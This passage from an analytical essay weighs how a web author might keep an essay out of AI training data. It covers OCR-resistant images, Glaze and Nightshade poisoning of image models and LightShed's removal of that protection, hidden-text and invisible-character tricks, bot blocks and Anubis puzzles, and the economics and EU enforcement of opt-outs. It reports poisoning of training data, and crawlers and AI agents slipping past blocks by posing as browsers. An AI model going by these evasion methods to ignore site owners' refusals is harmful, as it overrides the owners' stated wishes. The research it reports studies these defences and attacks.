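To resist screenshots, Ada would have to make the letters themselves hard for software to recognise. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, tried this with university assignments that they wanted students to read but not paste into a chatbot. They turned nine assignments into pictures, widened the spacing, varied the darkness of the letters and laid stripes over the text. Three recognition programs then extracted the text, and ChatGPT tried to complete each assignment from the result. A correct answer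 earned two points and a partly correct answer one.

| Recognition program | Character error rate, clean picture | Character error rate, altered picture | ChatGPT's points out of 18, clean | ChatGPT's points out of 18, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 2.3% | 100% | 17 | 0 |
| EasyOCR | 6.9% | 55.9% | 17 | 14 |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% | 48.1% | 16 | 10 |

EasyOCR's error rate exceeded 50%, yet ChatGPT lost only three points (converted from the percentages in the paper), so a language model can make good use of badly damaged text. The results varied a lot between collections. On a set of school reading passages, GOT-OCR2's character error rate rose from 0.8% to 90.4%.

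The picture may be nearly as hard for people to read. Salaun and colleagues showed their designs to four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology, who all found vertical stripes readable and diagonal ones unreadable. The combined design in the table had stripes at 25 degrees. The researchers have not yet measured how well ordinary readers can read the designs. They also gave ChatGPT only the extracted text, although a student could upload the screenshot.

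Another method changes individual pixels to mislead a particular recognition program. The strongest version produced character error rates of about 50% in the lines it altered. But such methods often needed thousands of trial runs against the program, and Ada wouldn't know which program a developer uses.

Posting an essay as an unaltered image might be enough for now. A pipeline that keeps only the text in a page's source would miss it, just as most of Mortensen's spammers missed the address he posted as an image. A developer who collects images would still get the essay.

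### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed

In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a program that protects an artist's style from imitation by making small changes to the artwork. According to Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab*, the altered work "appears dramatically different to the AI model" but much the same to people. A model trained on the altered pictures should learn the wrong style.

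Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage the model. An altered picture of a dog might still look like a dog to people but have features that a model associates with cats. A model trained on enough of these pictures captioned "dog" may start to draw cats when asked for a dog. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) write in *Nightshade* that earlier poisoning attacks typically needed altered samples to make up nearly 20% of the training set. Nightshade needs far fewer because it targets one prompt at a time, and even a set of billions of images has relatively few for any one prompt.

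Shan said in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) that the group had made it very hard to separate bad data from good, which would give companies a reason to work with artists instead of taking everything. Munging never had this purpose, since a munged address does no harm to a harvester that skips it.

Altered images turned out to be fairly easy to separate from unaltered ones. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public protection tools to make altered examples and trained a program to recognise the changes. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no unaltered ones. It can estimate the changes in a picture and remove them. The method also works on Glaze, and on protection schemes it was not trained on.

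A developer who used only the detector would skip the artists' pictures, and most artists would be satisfied. Removing the protection is worse for them because the developer can then train on the cleaned picture. The team says on the LightShed website that Glaze and Nightshade "cannot reliably prevent AI models from training" on protected images. They present the attack as a way to develop better defences and offer the code only to researchers, on request.

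The Glaze team had responded to an earlier attack, which used noisy upscaling to weaken the protection. The team's website describes protection as an ongoing battle in which the developers improve the tool and artists reapply it to their images. The team announced changes to the current version and conceded that the result would probably not be perfect.

I think this reply underestimates one difficulty, which is that an artist can replace the picture on her website but not the copy a developer has already downloaded. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) likewise says that the defender "has only one chance". As its title indicates, ready-made image models can now remove such protection, so an attacker doesn't need a specialised tool like LightShed.

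No one outside the AI companies knows whether Glaze or Nightshade has affected a commercial model. 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as Abuse* notes that only AI developers could answer the question and that they have little interest in doing so. For artists, treating a single image can take hours, and one who spoke to Scientific American could sometimes see the changes in her own work, which she called a "necessary sacrifice".

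### A dozen characters or a whole essay

A correspondent decodes Ada's munged address once, but visible swaps in her essay would burden every reader from beginning to end.

Sighted readers can still read the essay if the font is remapped, but a screen reader works from the stored text and would read "Uif hmbaf tisjolt" aloud. A search engine that indexes the stored text would not return the essay in a search for "glaze". Visitors who copy a sentence or use a translation tool would get gibberish. Posting the essay as a picture causes much the same problems. Ada could add a text description for screen readers, but then the crawler would get the essay from that description.

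Mortensen judges e-mail disguises partly by these costs. He rejects images because some people then have no way to reach the owner, and reversed text because it comes out backwards when someone copies it. One of the methods he likes best puts decoy text inside the address and hides it with the style instruction `display: none`, which browsers and screen readers both obey. Ada could do the same in her essay:

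```
The glaze shrinks <span class="x">less</span> more than the clay.
```

If her stylesheet hides everything in class "x", visitors see and hear the correct sentence. Software that ignores styles stores "The glaze shrinks less more than the clay," but a crawler that applies them would get the correct sentence. This method is the easiest on readers of those described here, but search engines may treat hidden words as spam.

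*ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar trick for a more modest purpose. It keeps every original character and adds invisible ones, mainly around the unusual words that seem to cause a model to memorise a passage. The developer still trains on the text, but the model should be less able to reproduce it. To measure this, the researchers tried to tell from a model's behaviour which texts it had trained on. The test's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.55, close to guessing, even when someone had tampered with the model to make it leak more.

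Liu and colleagues assume a developer who ignores crawling rules but makes no special effort to remove the protection. They argue that removing it perfectly without damaging normal text would take significant work. That seems doubtful for the simplest invisible characters, at least in English, where one line of code can delete them. Persian and some Indian scripts need a few of these characters, so a developer would have to be more careful with text in those scripts.

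### Logins and network blocks

Some people avoid munging by publishing no address at all. Their website has a contact form that sends the visitor's message to the server, which forwards it to the owner, so a harvester finds no address on the page. This works for Ada's address because people can write to her without seeing it. Her essay has to reach its readers, so she can only restrict who receives it.

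If Ada requires a login, the server sends the essay only to account holders. A training crawler normally has no account, and an operator who opened one would have to give some details and accept Ada's terms. But anyone with an account can copy the text, and software has made this easier. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026) tested what novices could collect from 35 sites, some of which had logins or bot checks. With AI agents, they could do complex scraping with one prompt and fewer than five corrections. A login would also keep out search engines and most casual readers.

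A network block leaves the page open to the public but refuses certain visitors, usually by name or network address. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how common this is by visiting 4,705 of the most popular websites in October 2026. They used the same software under different names and counted the sites that refused each name but let Chrome in.

| Name the visitor gave | Share of sites that refused it |
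|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An invented research bot | 5.7% |
| CCBot | 25.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% |

In robots.txt, 13% of the sites disallowed training crawlers, about half the share that blocked them. Less popular sites refused these three crawlers nearly as often as popular ones, at 20% to 22%. Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the popular sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI names.

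Blocking seems to have become much more common. In 2024, Liu and colleagues, who had tested whether crawlers obey bans in robots.txt, found that only 107 of 1,875 sites had switched on Cloudflare's "Block AI Bots" setting. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Some site owners block crawlers without objecting to AI training. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a community science group that gives its data away but had to block AI crawlers because they slowed its server.

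The table probably overstates how often sites refuse the real crawlers. The researchers sent their requests from network addresses that did not belong to OpenAI, Anthropic or Common Crawl, and many sites reject a request as fake if it uses a well-known crawler's name but comes from the wrong address. When the researchers used Anthropic's own fetcher for users' questions, it retrieved 77% of the pages that their imitation had been refused. They could not run the same check for training crawlers. However, 25% of less popular sites behind Cloudflare refused GPTBot and only 9% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a rule aimed specifically at training.

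Unlike robots.txt, a block stops a crawler even if its operator ignores requests, provided the crawler gives its real name. When Chen and colleagues had the same software call itself Chrome instead of using the names of AI crawlers, about 61% of the refusals disappeared. Crawlers that control a real browser get through even more often. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested four automated browsers on 10,000 websites and found that 7% to 15% of sites blocked them, depending on the browser's configuration.

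### Proof of work

Anubis, a free program for website owners, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the server sends the page. The browser receives a random string and has to find a number that, when combined with the string, produces a hash beginning with several zeros. It can only try one number after another, while the server needs a single calculation to check the answer. If the puzzle requires four zeros in hexadecimal notation, the average number of attempts is

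```
16^4 = 65,536
```

At a million attempts per second, a visitor would wait less than a tenth of a second. The puzzles would not slow a large crawler much either. A single processor at that speed could solve one for each of 40 million websites in about 30 days, and a developer has thousands of processors.

The larger obstacle is that the crawler has to run a script at all. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested 12 automated tools on sites they had set up with Anubis and other defences. Anubis stopped all three simple downloaders, which can't run scripts, but none of the three tools that control a browser or the six AI agents. They class GPTBot as a simple downloader, so Anubis should currently stop it.

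Scripts stopped most e-mail harvesters too, but if enough valuable sites used Anubis, an AI developer could switch to browser-based crawling, at a higher cost per page. Fayolle and colleagues also tested a combination of robots.txt, name filtering, a CAPTCHA and Anubis. The combination stopped most of the tools, but not OpenClaw, ChatGPT's agent or one version of Claude's browser extension. Solving a CAPTCHA at every visit would also annoy Ada's readers more than a short wait.

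The experiment used controlled visits, so it does not show how much crawling Anubis prevents on a busy public website. Anubis also blocks visitors who have switched off scripts, and owners who want their sites to appear in search results must let search engines' crawlers through.

### Feeding the collector junk

Some opponents of spam went beyond hiding addresses and poisoned the spammers' lists. They ran scripts that filled web pages with invented addresses, hoping that harvesters would collect them and spammers would waste time and money writing to them. Spammers could easily filter out addresses with an impossible format. Plausible ones were harder to remove, but if the domain was real, somebody else's mail server had to deal with the messages. Sending the extra messages also cost spammers little, since they often used hijacked computers.

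Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth does something similar to crawlers, leading suspected bots into AI-generated decoy pages meant to use up their time and computing power. AI developers mostly pay for their own computers, so the waste should hurt them more than it hurt spammers. But developers already filter out repetitive and low-quality pages, and can skip a website once they know it produces junk.

Decoy pages seem to be uncommon at the front of popular sites. Chen and colleagues found that 3% to 5% of sites served different content to visitors using AI crawlers' names than to a browser, but 2.9% did the same to the invented research bot, and most of the differences had ordinary technical causes. They compared at most three pages per site, so they could have missed decoys deeper in.

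A decoy, like a block, depends on recognising the crawler. If Ada's server mistook a search engine's crawler for a training crawler, the junk could appear in search results under her name.

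## What a collector gains and risks by ignoring a refusal

Most harvesters never decoded "at" and "dot", probably because the extra addresses were worth so little. One objection to comparing e-mail with AI training is that AI developers have much stronger incentives to collect. They have more money than spammers, better software and a constant need for text, so they might go to trouble that spammers avoided. In that case, Ada could learn nothing about her essay from the long survival of munged addresses.

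The objection is easier to test as a simple condition. A collector has reason to decode a disguise when

```
N × v > C + P
```

Here N is the number of hidden items, v is the value of each one to the collector, and C is the cost of decoding them. P is the expected penalty, the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

Whether a collector ignores a refusal depends on whether the work of getting around it would pay for itself, not on the collector's total wealth. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide. That is tiny compared with the AI industry, but it would easily pay a programmer to write one line of code to decode munged addresses.

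### A spammer and one line of code

*The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, examines a copy of a private spammers' forum from 2010. A million e-mail addresses sold there for $25 to $50. At the higher price, one address cost a two-hundredth of a cent.

Suppose a spammer has harvested pages containing 100,000 addresses written with "at" and "dot", and a programmer charges $20 to write and test a pattern that decodes them. The spammer is already breaking the law, so decoding the addresses doesn't increase his expected penalty.

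```
gain:  100,000 × $0.00005 = $5
cost:  $20 + $0           = $20
```

He would not bother. To break even, he would need 400,000 munged addresses.

The result depends on the price. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that the most successful customers of one spam network had lists of valid addresses that no other customer was using, so an address that most harvesters miss might sell for more than an ordinary one. At ten times the price, the same 100,000 addresses would bring in $50, and the pattern would be worth writing. But people who disguise their addresses may be less likely to buy anything. The decision is close, which may explain why some operators wrote decoders and most did not. In Mortensen's honeypot, writing "AT" and "DOT" still blocked 97% of spammers in 2026.

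Useless matches such as look@example.com would hardly affect the calculation, because the spam network's customers were already writing to large numbers of addresses that did not exist. Mail servers accepted only about 30% of the messages the network tried to send, and invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the errors.

A fraudster who targets academics would decide differently. For the scholars in the study by Huang and colleagues, a few rules for "at" and "dot" would find about 4,100 addresses that a plain search would miss. If each were worth ten cents to him, he would gain $410 from the same $20 of work.

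### What one page is worth to a developer

Ada's essay is one of roughly three billion pages in a Common Crawl cycle, and other pages probably cover most of what she knows about glazes. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared small language models trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out of crawling. As of January 2025, leaving those pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge. But excluding the major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research.

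The experiment used models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading models have. A developer competing for the last few points on a benchmark might miss the excluded pages more. Still, the result suggests that a developer can easily replace one potter's essay but not a medical publisher's archive. A single e-mail address is at least as easy to replace as the essay, since one list on the spam network's servers contained about 1.6 billion addresses.

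Developers do pay for some content. Their contracts with publishers are usually confidential, so the price per page is hard to work out, but Meta publishes an indirect price. It offers "heavily discounted" use of a model to customers who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers. *Day 0 support*, a notice from LiteLLM, a company whose software connects programs to AI models, lists a million tokens of input at $1.25 normally and $0.10 with permission to train. The discount on output is larger, from $4.25 to $0.20.

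Meta therefore gives up $1.15 for every million tokens its customers send. At that rate, a 2,000-token essay would be worth $0.0023. This is 46 times the price of an e-mail address on the spammers' forum, so the objection is right that a developer has more to gain from one item than a spammer does.

Meta's discount is only a rough guide to the value of an essay. Customers on the cheaper plan can make 100 requests a minute instead of 3,000, so some of the discount compensates them for a more limited service. Meta also presents the plan as a way to attract people who are still experimenting. But good writing is probably worth more than the average prompt. At Meta's rate, a 98,000-token book would be worth 11 cents, and no publisher would license a book for that.

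Multiplying the price of one page by the number of pages also understates what the whole web is worth to a developer. Three billion pages of 2,000 tokens each would come to $6.9 million, and a leading developer would pay far more than that to avoid losing all of them. A page is cheap while others can replace it. If enough owners refused, the replacements would disappear too, and each remaining page would become more valuable.

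### The same model for two different jobs

A traditional harvester needs separate code for each way of disguising an address, whereas a language model that can read both text and pictures can decode most disguises without anyone planning for them. The cost of decoding then depends mainly on how many pages the model reads, and a new disguise adds little to it.

Google Cloud's batch price for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models, is $0.125 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to a page of 2,000 tokens. It assumes ten output tokens for checking the page for an address or a refusal, and 2,000 for decoding an essay, because the model writes out the full text.

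| Job | Cost per page | What the collector gains |
|---|---|---|
| Find a munged address | $0.00026 | An address worth up to $0.00005 |
| Decode a disguised essay | $0.00175 | An essay worth about $0.0023 |
| Look for a refusal | $0.00026 | Nothing to train on |

A bulk harvester that used this model on every page would spend about five times what the addresses were worth, even if every page had an address. This may be why almost none of Mortensen's spammers followed his written instruction. The comparison is rough, because the address price is 16 years old and a small model on the harvester's own computer might cost less.

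Decoding a disguised essay would be worth slightly more than it costs. The margin is thin because the model has to write out the whole text, and output costs six times as much as input. Text disguised with, for example, a shifted alphabet also takes more tokens than ordinary English. But a developer with its own computers would pay less than Google's retail price, and it could undo simple swaps, such as thorn (þ) for "th", with find and replace for almost nothing.

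Looking for a refusal costs about a seventh as much as decoding an essay, but what the developer learns is that it should leave the page out. The condition for honouring refusals is therefore different:

```
P > C + N × v
```

In this version, N is the number of pages whose owners have refused, C is the cost of finding the refusals, and P is the expected penalty for using the pages anyway. More valuable content gives a developer more reason to decode a disguise and less reason to honour a refusal. A penalty has the opposite effect. Cheaper language models make it easier to decode disguises and to find refusals, but a developer that cares only about collecting will use them to decode essays and won't read the refusals in the footers.

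### A developer and three billion pages

Suppose a developer has the model check every page in a Common Crawl cycle for a refusal, before text extraction deletes the footers. One page in 1,000 has a refusal only in ordinary language, which is somewhat more than Lawenda's survey found among websites. Apart from Google's token prices and the size of the crawl, these figures are illustrative:

```
reading:     6 trillion tokens × $0.125 per million = $750,000
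answers:     30 billion tokens × $0.75 per million  =  $22,500
lost pages:  3 million pages × $0.0023              =   $6,900
total                                               = $779,400
```

The price does not depend much on the choice of model. Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model anyone can download, at $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output. With that model, the reading and the answers would cost about $848,000.

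In this example, the developer would lose less than 1% of the total pages by honouring the refusals, so the lost text is a smaller obstacle than the money it would have to spend to find the refusals. This would be different if they came from large publishers whose archives it could not replace.

The developer could also run a cheap search of every page for words such as "AI", "training" and "scraping" and send only the matches to the model. If 2% of the pages matched, running the model would cost $15,450, and the total, including the cost of the lost pages, would be $22,350. The search would miss some unusually worded refusals, but it should find "Please do not train AI on my essays".

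Either sum is small for a leading developer. Whether it would spend the money for purely financial reasons depends on P.

### Fines and settlements

Spammers often had little to fear because nobody could find them, as Unspam learned when it sued harvesters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have public addresses, lawyers and enough money to pay a judgment, and they want to keep selling their models in Europe.

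A provider that breaches its AI Act duty to have a policy for respecting reservations risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* explains. The European Commission can also have the model withdrawn from the EU market. If the developer in the example had an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. Spending $779,400 would be justified if the developer expected at least about a one in 385 chance of that fine, and the cheaper search would be justified at a chance of one in 13,400.

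The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the companies had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had not answered informal questions.

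A company that ignores such a request can expect a second request and then a fine for not answering. The Commission can also evaluate a model or order its provider to make changes, and it treats the 3% fine as a last resort. It seems to have fined nobody under these powers by early December. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and those staff also have to deal with safety and security.

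Ada could complain to the AI Office without suing anyone. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that any person or company can report a suspected violation that falls under the office's exclusive authority. The office can demand a developer's internal documents, which Ada has no practical way to obtain. But any fine would go to public funds, not to her.

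Her complaint would be fairly weak if it concerned only the sentence in her footer, because courts still disagree about whether such a sentence is valid and the Code of Practice does not commit its signatories to look for one. A complaint about an ignored robots.txt file would be much stronger. Robots.txt is also easier to honour, since a crawler can read it with a few lines of code. Both differences may help explain why most of the large companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt in tests. The threat of AI Act fines cannot fully explain this, because the tests took place before the Commission could impose any.

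The largest payment so far came under American law. On 20 July 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, about 91% of which had been claimed by authors or publishers. The total is more than seven times Rao and Reiley's estimate of the annual revenue of spammers and their merchants.

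The case concerned pirated copies, not whether authors had opted out of AI training. In 2025 another judge, William Alsup, had found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. Ada publishes her essay on an open website, so the settlement does not suggest that a developer would have to pay her for ignoring her footer.

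It does give some idea of how large P can become when the defendant is a known company and the owners can identify what it took. Anthropic could have bought most of the books for far less than $3,000 each, so collecting them unlawfully cost much more than doing it lawfully would have, which is rarely true for a spammer.

### Scrapers, brokers and dataset builders

Large developers can buy text as well as collect it themselves. Someone without a public name can scrape Ada's essay, ignore her refusal and sell the text to a data broker, who resells it to a developer. The scraper is about as hard to find as a spammer. The developer's own crawler may never have visited her site, and the developer can truthfully say that it obeys robots.txt.

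As Wolters Kluwer notes, the AI Act's fines for model providers do not apply to LAION, because it builds datasets and other organisations train models on them. LAION still has to follow copyright law, but it won its case in Hamburg under the research exception.

Buying or downloading a collection does not necessarily protect a developer, because the developer makes its own copies when it trains a model and needs a legal basis for them. Anthropic agreed to pay even though it had taken its books from pirate websites, not from the authors. Those authors could make claims for particular books, but Ada would first have to find out that her essay was in a broker's private collection and show that the developer had bought that collection.

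Suppose there is a one in ten chance that anyone discovers the use of refused pages, a one in ten chance of proving it, and a one in ten chance that the refusals count as valid. These figures are also illustrative, and they treat each chance as conditional on the one before. The expected penalty is then

```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $300 million = $300,000
```

That is too little to justify having a model read every page, but more than enough to justify the $22,350 search. If buying from a broker cut the chance of discovery to one in 200, the expected penalty would fall to $15,000, and a developer that considered only money would not run even the cheaper search. A developer might still run it to protect its reputation, or because its managers think it should respect the owners' wishes.

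In October 2026 Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used copyright licences, told the European Commission that collectors do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. This claim is too sweeping for the large companies' named training crawlers but plausible for scrapers that hide their identity. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) acknowledges that people who want to comply find it hard to determine a work's copyright status and follow the many kinds of reservation.

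It proposes a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. With a registry, a developer could look up Ada's site instead of paying to run a model on her footer, so honouring her refusal would cost almost nothing. Such a list would also avoid the main danger of the Do Not Email registry, because the address of a public website is not secret.

Creative Commons also wants better ways to identify bots, with safeguards for privacy and the public interest that must not be abused to let in deceptive, blacklisted bots. Reliable identification would make it easier to hold developers responsible for their crawlers. It would help much less against scrapers disguised as the Chrome browser, whose operators have no more reason to check an opt-out registry than spammers had to respect a Do Not Email list.
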